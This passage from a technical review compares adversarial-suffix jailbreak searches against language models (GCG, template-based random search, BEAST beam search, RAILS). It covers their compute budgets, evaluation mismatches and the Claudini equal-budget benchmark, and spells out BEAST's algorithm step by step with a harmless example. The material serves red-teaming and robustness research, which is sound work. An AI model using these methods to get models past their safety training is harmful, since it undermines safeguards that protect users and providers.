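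They recommend tuning the template first, then reusing a suffix or refining it with a method such as random search, and finally looking for weaknesses specific to the model. They prefer random search to gradient-guided methods because it is simpler and uses less memory, not because they had shown that it finds better suffixes from the same start.

Their entry in a 2024 competition shows that an attack can be adapted without a template. Entrants had to find secret trigger strings that the organisers had planted in five versions of Llama-2-7B. Random search over the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens was very inefficient. But the five models came from the same base model, so the researchers compared their token embeddings to find tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually far. This cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Random search over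 those tokens achieved the best overall score. The version they submitted used gradients for some models and did slightly better still.

This is good advice for testing whether a model is safe, since real attackers will adapt too and one working attack is enough to show a weakness. But it makes success rates a poor measure of how well the search itself works, because they also reflect the time and skill that went into the template.

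### Why a templated search and a bare GCG are not a fair pair

Many published comparisons use a prompt template for random search but not for GCG. Boreiko and colleagues ran random search with the template on ten open models, but ran GCG with only the request and a suffix. Random search succeeded on 89% of requests on average and GCG on 28%. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 95% and 9%. The attacks differ both in how they search and in the text around the suffix, so either could explain the gap. Separating the two effects would require also running GCG with the template and random search without it.

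Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. More data would make both numbers more precise without making them comparable. A defender can still learn from Boreiko and colleagues' results which complete attack was stronger, but the stronger attack did not necessarily use the better search.

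The benchmark *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports query counts that are not directly comparable. On Llama-2, it reports a 90% success rate for the templated attack after an average of 25 queries, and 3% for GCG after 256,000. The paper acknowledges that the 25 queries exclude those spent tuning the template and finding the starting suffix. On Vicuna, the templated attack averaged two queries, which leaves hardly any room for a search. An attacker with many requests does benefit from spreading the setup queries over all of them, but GCG had to start from scratch for each request.

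The same mismatch can favour gradient-guided methods. *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a large advantage for a gradient-guided method that uses question templates, but its GCG baseline ran without them. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses the templated attack in tests on seven open models and calls it grey-box, which describes only the attack's access to the model. A high success rate there wouldn't show how much an attacker gains from log-probabilities, because the template works without them.

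Even the GCG figure in such comparisons is uncertain. Andriushchenko and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B and credit it to the paper that introduced PAIR, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), but a version of that paper gives 2%. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects figures of 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% from four other papers. *JailbreakBench* attributes its low figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

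If GCG's 54% without the template is right, random search with the template did no better on Llama-2-7B, at 50%. In that case, random search's whole lead over GCG came from self-transfer, which GCG didn't use.

A better design varies one part at a time. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) tested 50 harmful questions alone, with one of ten templates, with one of ten learned suffixes, and with both. The templates were more effective with suffixes than without them. To compare two searches this way, researchers would give both searches the same template and starting suffix, or give them neither. RAILS used neither, and its 80% success rate on Llama-2-7B shows that random search can succeed without them.

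## How does beam search build a suffix from the model's own predictions?

Beam search builds a suffix from left to right, one token at a time, keeping several unfinished versions as it goes, whereas GCG, random search and RAILS start with a complete suffix and edit it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a beam search attack called BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack). The attacker lets the target model continue the user's request and picks the continuations that make a compliant reply more likely.

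The attacker chooses three numbers: the beam width $k_1$, the number of extensions per suffix $k_2$, and the suffix length $L$. The search then runs as follows:

1. Give the model the request, leaving the user's message open, and read its probabilities for the next token. Sample $k_1$ different tokens. Each one starts a suffix, and together they form the beam.
2. For each suffix in the beam, read the next-token probabilities again and sample $k_2$ different tokens. This gives $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates, each one token longer than before.
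3. Close the user's message after each candidate and measure the perplexity of the target string as the reply.
4. Keep the $k_1$ candidates with the lowest perplexity.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the suffixes have $L$ tokens. Return the candidate with the lowest perplexity from any round, which may be shorter than $L$.

For a prompt $x$ and a target of $d$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_d$, the perplexity is

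$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log p(t_i \mid x,\, t_{1:i-1})\right).$$

This is the exponential of the average loss per target token, so it ranks candidates in the same order as GCG's loss.

### A harmless example

The origami model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other three target tokens 0.9, so the target's perplexity is 3.42. Suppose $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both 2, and the first two sampled tokens are "for" and "using". The table shows invented results for the next two rounds, in which only the probability of "Sure" changes.

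| Round | Candidate | Probability of "Sure" | Perplexity of the target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | for my | 0.020 | 2.88 | Kept |
| 2 | for the | 0.012 | 3.27 | Dropped |
| 2 | using thin | 0.015 | 3.09 | Kept |
| 2 | using blue | 0.008 | 3.62 | Dropped |
| 3 | for my niece | 0.040 | 2.42 | Kept |
| 3 | for my class | 0.030 | 2.60 | Kept |
| 3 | using thin card | 0.025 | 2.72 | Dropped |
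| 3 | using thin foil | 0.018 | 2.95 | Dropped |

After round 3, both surviving suffixes begin with "for my", so the search can no longer try any that begin with "using", even if "using blue" would have worked well with a few more tokens.

The main weakness of building a suffix, compared with editing one, is that the search can't undo its early choices. Step 3 scores every unfinished suffix as if it were finished, so the search drops a beginning that would score well only after more tokens are added. It also never revises a token, whereas random search can change any position at any time. If the fourth token looks like a mistake by the thirtieth, beam search can recover only if the beam still holds a suffix with a different fourth token, and by then every suffix in the beam may share the same one.

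A BEAST run also ends after $L$ rounds, whereas an attacker can continue random search as long as it keeps finding improvements. To use more compute on BEAST, the attacker has to widen the beam, lengthen the suffix or start again. *Claudini* (2026), a benchmark that gives attacks equal compute, runs several independent beam searches to use the full amount.

### What a run costs

The search scores no candidates in the first round and $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates in each of the other $L-1$ rounds. With $k_1 = k_2 = 10$ and $L = 20$, it scores 19 × 100 = 1,900 candidates. It also reads the next-token probabilities 191 times, once at the start and then once for each of the 10 suffixes in every later round.

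Sadasivan and colleagues used larger default settings, with both widths set to $k = 15$ and $L$ set to 40. These settings give 8,775 scored candidates and 586 readings of the next-token probabilities. GCG uses 256,000 forward passes, about 29 times the number of candidates BEAST scores.

The beam width $k$ sets the trade-off between speed and success. On Vicuna-7B, $k = 3$ succeeded on 66% of requests in 10 seconds each, and $k = 15$ succeeded on 98% in 2.65 minutes. If both runs built 40 tokens, the wider beam scored 25 times as many candidates in about 16 times the time. A wider beam can do worse under a tight time limit because each token takes longer. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced $k$ to 9 for the one-minute test on Vicuna-13B because the search couldn't add enough tokens in time with $k = 15$.

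### Why the suffixes are more readable than GCG's

Unlike GCG, which selects tokens without checking whether they fit the surrounding text, BEAST selects only from tokens that the model has sampled as continuations, so each one is at least somewhat plausible after the tokens before it. This is enough because BEAST builds the suffix from left to right. If it replaced a token in the middle of a finished suffix, the new token could fit the text before it but clash with the text after it.

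Readability falls as $k_2$ rises. Suppose the model puts 90% of its probability on five tokens. With $k_2 = 3$, the search will mostly sample from those five, but with $k_2 = 15$ it must sample 15 different tokens, at least ten of them from the remaining 10%. The selection step then favours whichever token best serves the target, even if it reads oddly.

Even so, these suffixes are readable only in a relative sense. Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate the model's answers and told them on the rating form to ignore the "gibberish suffix". *FLRT* borrowed BEAST's way of proposing tokens and added an explicit penalty for improbable text. The resulting prompts had low perplexity, but many repeated one token dozens of times or made no sense to a person. *FLRT* addressed this by averaging the perplexity over several models and penalising repetition. Low perplexity still helps an attacker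 get past filters that flag improbable text, even when the text would not fool a human reader.

Because the suffix continues the prompt, it also tends to pick up the prompt's content. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes using BEAST on multiple-choice questions, with the suffix placed between the question and the answer choices. If the suffix had come after the answer choices, they could have leaked into it.

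### What access BEAST needs

BEAST needs the model's next-token distribution at the end of an unfinished user message, or at least samples from it, and the probability of every token in the target string. Random search needs only the probability of the target's first token.

The first requirement is hard to meet through a typical chat API. The provider's software closes the user's message before the model generates anything, so the model predicts the start of its reply rather than the rest of the request. An attacker could generate candidate tokens with a local model and use the target only to score them, but the suffix would then follow the local model's predictions rather than the target's. All seven models in the original jailbreak tests were open-weight, which gave the researchers everything the search needs.

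### The original results

Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on the first 100 requests from AdvBench, using one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics processor. They generated five responses to each finished prompt and counted the attack as successful if string matching found at least one without a refusal.

| Model | No attack | BEAST, one minute | BEAST, two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 96% |
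| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 87% |
| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 12% |

Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia complied with nearly every request without an attack, so their results provide almost no evidence about BEAST. The best evidence for BEAST comes from the two Vicuna models. The one-minute runs on Vicuna-7B also used $k = 15$, and at a constant pace they would have had time for about 15 of the 40 tokens.

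Sadasivan and colleagues chose AutoDAN rather than GCG to represent gradient-based attacks in this comparison. AutoDAN is a slower method that aims for readable suffixes, and it succeeded on 20% of requests to Vicuna-7B in one minute and 70% in 66 minutes. Zou and colleagues had reported 99% for GCG on the same model, about the same as BEAST's 98% without a time limit. The original results therefore show that beam search is fast, but not that it finds jailbreaks GCG would miss.

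BEAST can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds up the model's raw next-token scores over all the requests, samples tokens from the combined distribution, and ranks candidates by their total loss. Sadasivan and colleagues built two such suffixes, each from ten requests, and tried them on 80 others. The suffixes succeeded on 84% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 68% with Vicuna-13B. A narrower beam of 10 lowered these rates to 79% and 48%.

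### Why Llama-2 resisted

Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge the low rate on Llama-2 as a limitation of the attack. Some of the successes may also be doubtful. In the one example they print, the suffix turned a request for a fake news story about a politician into a request for an April Fools' joke, and the model wrote a story about a faked alien invasion. String matching counts this as a jailbreak. A readable suffix is more likely than GCG's gibberish to change the meaning of a request, because the model can interpret it as part of the request.

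Readable suffixes can still work on Llama-2, despite its resistance to BEAST. *FLRT* reports that its prompts, with an average perplexity of 33, got Llama-2-7B to perform 96% of 520 tasks. Its search used BEAST's proposals but could also insert, swap and delete tokens, and it replaced most of the usual loss with one that imitates a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply. Because *FLRT* changed both the search and the loss, we can't tell from this result which of them limited BEAST.

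The fixed length may be part of the problem. For one harmful request, *FLRT* reports a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ that Llama-3-8B opens with "Sure" and 4 × 10⁻⁶ that it opens with "Here". BEAST has 39 scored rounds at its default length. Raising the probability to 0.5 in those rounds would take an average factor of 2.3 per round for "Sure" and 1.35 for "Here". A search that edits its suffix can make up for smaller gains by running longer.

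### Why later tests found much lower rates

Nurlanov and colleagues report far lower figures for BEAST in their RAILS paper: 0% on Llama-2, 4.9% on Llama-3, 12.2% on Vicuna-7B, 26.8% on Baichuan2 and 92.6% on Qwen. The Vicuna figure is surprising because BEAST reached 89% after one minute in the original test.

The source of these numbers is unclear. The caption credits the figures for competing attacks to *HarmBench* and to Boreiko and colleagues. But Boreiko and colleagues found 3% on Llama-2-7B and 2% on Llama-3-8B, and they didn't test Vicuna-7B, Qwen or Baichuan2. *HarmBench* is an unlikely source too, because it doesn't seem to have included BEAST. Boreiko and colleagues adapted *HarmBench*'s code for three of their five attacks but had to use the official code for BEAST.

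Apart from a small rounding difference, all five percentages are multiples of 1/41, as are most of the other figures in the same table, including those for RAILS. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore probably ran BEAST themselves on 41 requests, which would make the rates 0, 2, 5, 11 and 38 successes. They describe their settings for it only as "standard settings from the literature". They also say that BEAST uses an auxiliary model to propose token substitutions. The original appends tokens proposed by the target model, so they tested a different attack if their code matched their description.

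Boreiko and colleagues document their own test much better, so it is more useful for finding the cause.

| | Sadasivan and colleagues | Boreiko and colleagues | Nurlanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from AdvBench | 300 from *HarmBench* | *HarmBench*, probably 41 |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | *HarmBench* classifier | Classifier, following *HarmBench* |
| Responses per prompt | Five, one success is enough | One | Not stated for BEAST |
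| Settings | $k = 15$, $L = 40$ (7B models) | $k = 15$, $L = 40$ | Not stated |
| Time limit | One or two minutes | None | Not stated |
| Vicuna-7B | 89% to 96% | Not tested | 12.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% to 93% | 32% | Not tested |
| Llama-2-7B | 9% to 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Not tested | 2% | 4.9% |

The number of responses could explain much of the drop on Vicuna-13B from 93% to 32%. If each response to a prompt avoids refusal with probability $q$, at least one of five does so with probability $1-(1-q)^5$. A success rate of 93% is then compatible with a $q$ of only 41% if every prompt is equally effective. This is the most extreme case, because real prompts vary in effectiveness, and the more they vary, the less the extra responses matter. The judge could account for most of the rest. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand and found that the *HarmBench* classifier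 missed 18% of the real successes, which would lower 41% to about 34%. A smaller budget can't explain the drop, because they used the same beam width and removed the time limit.

Boreiko and colleagues made the task harder in two other ways. They gave every model the safety-focused system prompt written for Llama-2, while the original examples show the Vicuna models with an ordinary prompt that asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers. They also took their requests from a different benchmark. They didn't vary these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

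The same calculation doesn't explain the 12.2% on Vicuna-7B. An 89% success rate with five responses implies at least 36% with one sampled response, or 29% after allowing for successes the classifier misses. Lenient judging in the original study probably doesn't explain the result either. Sadasivan and colleagues showed 50 prompts and Vicuna-7B's responses to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, with five workers for each pair. The workers judged that the model had given the requested information 96% of the time, compared with 98% by string matching.

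The way the model generates its response could matter more. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks its most probable token. A prompt that succeeds in 36% of sampled responses may then fail every time, because a refusal is still the most likely opening. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with five attacks, including BEAST. Sampling many responses instead of one greedy response raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute. Their baseline gave BEAST a single greedy response, although the original BEAST study had sampled five. A later test can therefore use BEAST's original search settings and still make it look weaker.

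Differences in code could also matter. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for such tests, warns that implementations of attacks and benchmarks "diverge in subtle but consequential ways". With BEAST, for example, a programmer who closed the user's message too early would sample openings for the reply instead of continuations of the request. Researchers also keep writing new versions, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes reimplementing BEAST and five other attacks from scratch. The 92.6% on Qwen shows that Nurlanov and colleagues' version could work well on at least one model. But BEAST's poor result on Vicuna-7B is odd, because in the same table GCG succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Vicuna-7B and only 80.5% of those to Qwen.

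The evidence on Llama-2 is more consistent, since BEAST rarely succeeded on this model in any of the three tests. If its true success rate were 3%, as Boreiko and colleagues found, a test on 41 requests would produce no successes 29% of the time. At 12%, this would happen only about 0.5% of the time. Using five responses and a more lenient judge could account for about the difference between 3% and 12%. On Vicuna-7B, the 12.2% is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used. Running the official code on one set of requests, with both judges and with both one and five responses, would show how much of the gap comes from the evaluation.

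## Which search wins when both get the same budget?

In the published tests that come closest to an equal-budget comparison, gradient-guided search wins, but by very different amounts. On jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B, it leads by 3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When the model has to output an exact harmful string, gradients seem to save about a third of the loss queries. When the target is a string of random tokens, the gradient-free searches finish far behind GCG. The tests count the budget in different ways, some of which favour one kind of search.

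### Four ways to count a budget

The simplest budget is the number of loss queries, which are measurements of a candidate's loss on the target model. This suits an attacker who pays for each API query, but it leaves out any computation on the attacker's own hardware. In Hayase and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, each iteration scored 8,192 candidates on a local proxy model and sent only the best 32 to the API, so only those 32 count as loss queries.

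A count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of the computation, covers the local work too. For a model with $N$ parameters, not counting embeddings, and a text of $T$ tokens, the usual estimates are

$$\text{forward pass} \approx 2NT, \qquad \text{backward pass} \approx 4NT.$$

Each test takes more FLOPs when the text is longer, so searching inside a long template uses more compute. A FLOP count still leaves out work done before the run. Boreiko and colleagues, who use this measure in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, point out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. The count similarly omits the work that went into making templates and pre-made suffixes.

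Running time depends on the hardware and on how well the search uses it. The 512 tests in a GCG iteration are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once. A random search that tests one change at a time must wait for each result before proposing the next. Zhao and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per GCG iteration on Llama-2-7B, or about 18 milliseconds per test. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 20.9 minutes for 4,000 iterations on Llama-3-8B, or about 310 milliseconds per test. Both used an A100. The models, prompts and software differ, but batching probably explains much of the gap. A gradient-free search can also use batches, as RAILS does when it tests 1,024 random swaps per iteration.

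The last budget is memory. A forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs those results from every layer.

### What the gradient costs

In each iteration, GCG computes the gradient once, with one forward and one backward pass, and then tests candidates with 512 forward passes. By the estimates above, a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, so the gradient takes as much as three. This adds 0.6% to the compute used for testing. Over 500 iterations, it adds the equivalent of 1,500 forward passes to the 256,000 used for testing.

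The gradient computation's share stays small even if the attacker reduces the compute each test needs. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens before the suffix, 20 in the suffix and 10 in the target. All the candidates share the first 100 tokens, so the software can process those once and then run only the other 30 for each test. If the gradient computation still covers all 130 tokens, it takes as much compute as 13 of these shorter tests, or 2.5% of the iteration's 512.

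Dropping the gradient saves almost no compute in GCG because GCG uses each gradient for so many tests. Keeping it lowers total compute if it cuts the number of tests by even 1%. A search that recomputed the gradient before every test would use the compute of four forward passes per test instead of one, so the gradient would have to cut the number of tests by three quarters just to match the compute of a search without it.

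Gradient-free search has a greater advantage when the budget is memory, which is one reason Andriushchenko and colleagues gave for preferring it. Testing one candidate at a time takes little more memory than ordinary use of the model. The advantage over GCG may be smaller for a search that runs large batches, because processing hundreds of prompts together also takes memory. An attacker who runs short can split a batch into smaller ones, but splitting doesn't reduce the memory GCG needs for the backward pass through a single prompt.

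### Jailbreaks: a gap too small to measure

Nurlanov and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison on jailbreaks when they tested their search method, RAILS, on Llama-2-7B. They gave GCG and a plain version of RAILS the same suffix length (20 tokens), 250,000 loss evaluations each and one final attempt per request. The plain version used the usual loss and random token swaps, without the other parts of RAILS. GCG succeeded on 45 ± 5% of requests and the plain search on 42 ± 4%.

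They conclude that simple local search minimises the loss as effectively as gradient-based methods. The result doesn't quite support this, because the comparison reports success rates, not the losses the two searches reached. The margins are also wide. If they are standard errors, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 15 points for GCG to a lead of about 10 for random search.

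A success rate at a single budget is also a poor measure of speed. If most of a search's successes come early in the run, another search that needs 50% more queries may end up with almost the same success rate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* avoids this problem by plotting success against compute for GCG and BEAST. On the classifiers it tested, GCG's success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, so two searches could differ considerably in speed and still have the same success rate at some budgets. But the study used different suffix lengths for the two attacks, 10 tokens for GCG and 25 for BEAST.

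The full RAILS method reached 80% with the same 250,000 evaluations, but nearly all of the rise came from its selection stage, which GCG didn't have in this test. GCG would probably gain from adding the same stage. The gap between 80% and 45% therefore shows the value of checking candidates against real responses and isn't evidence about gradients. The larger gap in the paper's main results, 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG, is even less informative because the GCG figure comes from other papers and the budgets don't match.

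### Exact strings: gradients save about a third of the queries

Hayase and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B on a harder task, in which the model had to output an exact harmful string. Their gradient-free search beat the original GCG by about 30%, but it also chose positions differently. Comparing it with their other version, which chose positions in the same improved way but kept the gradient, shows the gradient's effect.

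| Search | Uses the gradient | Loss queries for the same success rate (original GCG = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GCG | Yes | 100 |
| Improved position choice | Yes | About 50 |
| Improved position choice | No | About 70 to 77 |

The range in the last row reflects two readings of "about 30%". If the search needed 30% fewer queries, the figure is 70. If it was 1.3 times as efficient, the figure is 77. Going from there to 50 is a saving of 29% to 35%, or roughly a third. (The 30% could also refer to the success rate at a fixed number of queries, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.)

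An attacker with the weights can use the gradient to save queries with little extra compute. The improved search needs fewer tests per iteration than GCG, but even with only 100 tests, the gradient would add just 3% to the compute. An attacker without the weights would need about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many queries, though a good starting suffix or template can make a much larger difference.

A second experiment by Hayase and colleagues suggests that the quality of the shortlist matters a great deal. They attacked Vicuna-7B with 512 candidates per iteration for up to 500 iterations, always measuring the true loss on that model. The attack produced 79.1% of the 574 target strings when it ranked replacements by Vicuna-7B's own gradients, but 38.8% when it used gradients from Vicuna-13B, a larger model of the same family.

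A poor shortlist may even be worse than none. GCG never tests a token outside the shortlist, so a misleading gradient can exclude a good replacement that a random draw would always have some chance of finding. The gradient-free search did better than the original GCG on a similar task, which fits this explanation. But it also chose its positions more carefully, so these results don't show how random tokens would have compared with Vicuna-13B's gradients in otherwise identical searches.

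### Three complete attacks under the same fluency limit

Boreiko and colleagues compared complete attacks, including random search with its template, and held them all to the same fluency test. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, including web pages, code and Reddit posts, and used these counts to compute the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt. A prompt fails if the perplexity of any stretch exceeds a fixed limit, set so that 99.9% of natural text passes.

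Almost no suffix from GCG or random search passed this test at first, so Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to it. They restricted GCG's shortlist to tokens that kept the prompt within the limit. Random search drew its proposals from the 100,000 most common token pairs and accepted a change only if it lowered the loss and the prompt still passed. BEAST resampled its continuations until they passed. The success rates below are averages over ten models. The last column, calculated from the paper's settings, gives the maximum number of forward passes each attack could use per request, counting each backward pass as two forward passes.

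| Attack | Success without the limit | Success when adapted to the limit | Maximum forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with template | 89% | 82% | 100,000 |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 257,500 |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 9,400 |

The fluency limit didn't change the ranking of the three attacks. BEAST lost no points on average because its suffixes were already fairly fluent, but it was still the weakest. Random search lost the most points but kept a large lead. Keeping its suffixes fluent also took more compute. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the median rose from 3.4 × 10¹⁶ to 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

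Boreiko and colleagues held these attacks to the same fluency limit but not the same compute budget. They let each attack run until it met its own stopping rule and recorded the FLOPs it used. GCG could use about 2.5 times as many forward passes as random search, although the template made each of random search's passes longer. Too few tests are therefore unlikely to explain GCG's low success rate. Part of the explanation is that GCG didn't have the template.

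Random search also had an advantage after the search ended. Boreiko and colleagues took suffixes from up to ten evenly spaced points in its run and had the judge check the response to each one, but they describe no such step for GCG. This step resembles the selection stage of RAILS, which added about 35 points on Llama-2-7B. It may have added less here, with at most ten candidates instead of 100, but it makes the 89% and the 28% even harder to compare.

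GCG's lead over BEAST may not come from the gradient. Both ran without a template, but GCG could use about 27 times as many forward passes as BEAST, and BEAST can't revise a token once it has chosen it. Either difference alone could explain the lead.

### Random targets: gradient-guided search wins clearly

The best evidence for gradient-guided search comes from *Claudini*, a study in which AI coding agents designed new search algorithms to compete with more than 30 existing ones. In one benchmark, which involves no harmful requests, the search must make the model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary by changing only a 15-token suffix. The researchers removed the parts of each attack that help only with jailbreaks, such as templates and refusal penalties, so that the benchmark would measure the search alone.

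Every search got 10¹⁷ FLOPs per target. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 25-token text, this allows about 285,000 forward passes, or somewhat fewer once the chat format adds tokens. The budget is therefore close to the 250,000 evaluations in the RAILS test. The table gives the average loss on targets the agents hadn't seen. The ranks are among the 33 entries for existing methods.

| Search | Uses gradients | Rank | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average of five models |
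|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM, a variant of GCG | Yes | 1 | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | Yes | 8 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| LLS, a genetic algorithm | No | 22 | 8.66 | 9.97 | 10.51 |
| Random search without its template | No | 27 | 9.82 | 12.74 | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 28 | 11.11 | 13.34 | 13.01 |
| BEAST | No | 29 | 11.34 | 14.91 | 13.58 |
| Best-of-N, adapted to keep improvements | No | 30 | 13.59 | 16.63 | 15.73 |
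| Best agent-designed search (v82) | Yes | – | 4.49 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

The paper's formula sums the loss over the ten target tokens, but the reported values make sense only as averages per token. A model that gave all of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have an average loss of 10.4. Random search, at 9.82, barely improved on this, and RAILS and BEAST did worse. GCG's 4.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.6% for each target token, roughly 290 times that of random search. This is still far too low to produce the target reliably, so the ranking mostly compares partial progress toward it.

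All of the top 21 entries use gradients, though seven other gradient-based methods finished behind LLS. Improving the gradient seems to have helped. I-GCG-LSGM is essentially GCG with the gradient rescaled as it passes back through the model's layers, and its average loss was 3.23, compared with 4.43 for GCG. If nothing else differed between them, the improvement came from a better shortlist of candidate tokens.

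The best agent-designed searches rely more on gradients than GCG does, which uses them only to shortlist candidate tokens. They build on a method that treats each position in the suffix as a weighted mixture of tokens, adjusts the weights by following the gradient, and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token. Two of these searches tied for the lowest average loss, at 1.85. On Llama-2-7B, however, they did no better than GCG, and ordinary GCG with automatically tuned settings got the best result, 3.05.

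### Was the benchmark fair to gradient-free search?

*Claudini* warns that a low rank in this comparison doesn't mean a method is weak at jailbreaking. The comparison ran random search without its template, its pre-made starting suffixes or its focus on a single target token. Focusing on one token makes sense when a model that begins with "Sure" tends to go on to answer, but it doesn't help when the other nine target tokens are unrelated to the first.

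Tuning also favoured the methods that were already ahead, because the researchers ran an automatic search for better settings only on 25 of the best existing methods. Random search, RAILS and BEAST ranked too low to be included. But tuning lowered GCG's average loss only from 4.43 to 3.26, and a similar gain would leave random search far behind even untuned GCG.

RAILS may have been optimizing mostly for a different goal from the benchmark's. The paper lists the changes made to each adapted method, and RAILS isn't on the list. If it kept its original loss, nine tenths of the weight went to prefix matching, whereas the benchmark scored all ten tokens equally. Random search did use the benchmark's loss, though, and scored only slightly better than RAILS.

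Another reason BEAST was poorly suited to the task is that it proposes only tokens that are likely continuations under the model, and a suffix that makes a model output random tokens may need to contain unlikely ones.

The benchmark doesn't include a version of GCG that chooses replacements at random and keeps everything else the same, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the gradient. Still, five gradient-free methods that propose changes in quite different ways all finished well behind GCG, which a flaw in one implementation wouldn't explain.

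### Why hard targets may favour gradients

A jailbreak search has to make the target's opening more likely, and much of the rest then follows, as "Sure" makes "here" more likely. In the origami example, raising the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 50% was enough. In a random target, the first token doesn't make the second more likely, so the suffix has to make each of the ten tokens likely separately.

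Working suffixes are also extremely rare for random targets. A model that always picks its most probable token gives exactly one ten-token output for each suffix, and Llama-2's vocabulary allows 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible outputs. On average, therefore, at most one suffix in 10⁴⁵ produces a given target. Suffixes that jailbreak a weakly trained model must be far more common, because RAILS found its first one for Vicuna after an average of 12 iterations.

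A search progresses through small improvements, so the share of replacements that lower the loss matters more than the chance of hitting a working suffix at random. Suppose a replacement from the gradient's shortlist is 20 times as likely to lower the loss as a random one. The table shows the chance that a batch of 512 candidates contains at least one improvement.

| Random replacements that help | Random batch | Batch from the shortlist |
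|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

When improvements are common, both searches make progress in almost every iteration, and the gradient helps only by adding more improvements to choose from. Its advantage approaches the full factor of 20 when improvements are rare, because a random batch then usually contains none. However, the gradient may be less informative on hard targets, which would reduce this advantage.

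The three tests fit this pattern. Gradients made no measurable difference on jailbreaks, cut queries by about a third on exact strings, and made a very large difference on random tokens. Exact strings seem harder than jailbreaks. Hayase and colleagues found that AutoDAN, which works well as a jailbreak on some models, produced at most one of the 574 strings on Vicuna-7B, even with suffixes of about 70 tokens. But the three tests used different searches, models and measures of success, so they can't establish a trend.

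Gemma-2-2B also complicates the explanation. GCG reached a lower loss on it than on the other four models in *Claudini*'s benchmark, so it doesn't look like a hard case, yet random search fell further behind GCG there than on any other model except Gemma-7B. Random search wasn't short of tests either, since the same FLOP budget allows about a million forward passes on a model of that size. Gradients may therefore matter most where random replacements rarely help, even if the target is easy for a gradient-guided search.

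Good suffixes for random targets exist, and finding one doesn't require a gradient. One of the coding agents in *Claudini* copied the ten target tokens into the 15-token starting suffix. Its search then reached an average loss of 0.04 on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 4.02 for I-GCG-LSGM. The researchers left this result out of the main comparison because they wanted to test search algorithms rather than starting points.

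## How much does a token gradient say about the effect of changing a token?

A token gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in the suffix, but a search can only swap whole tokens. The better the gradient predicts the effect of those swaps, the more an attacker loses by not having it. In the budget-matched tests, gradients made no measurable difference on jailbreaks but a very large difference on random targets.

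### The first-order estimate

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and computes everything else from these lists. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the current token at position $i$ and $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement $v$. Entry $v$ of the one-hot vector multiplies $e_v$, so by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is

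$$g_{v,i} = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top} e_v .$$

Close to $e_i$, the loss is nearly linear. Extending that straight line all the way to $e_v$ gives the estimate

$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) - \mathcal{L}(e_i) \approx \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v - e_i) = g_{v,i} - g_{c,i},$$

where $c$ is the current token. The predicted change in loss is therefore the gradient times the difference between the two embeddings. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, use this derivation to explain how GCG ranks tokens. The term $g_{c,i}$ is the same for every replacement at a given position, so GCG can ignore it when it shortlists tokens there. But it differs between positions, so it could help a search decide which position to change.

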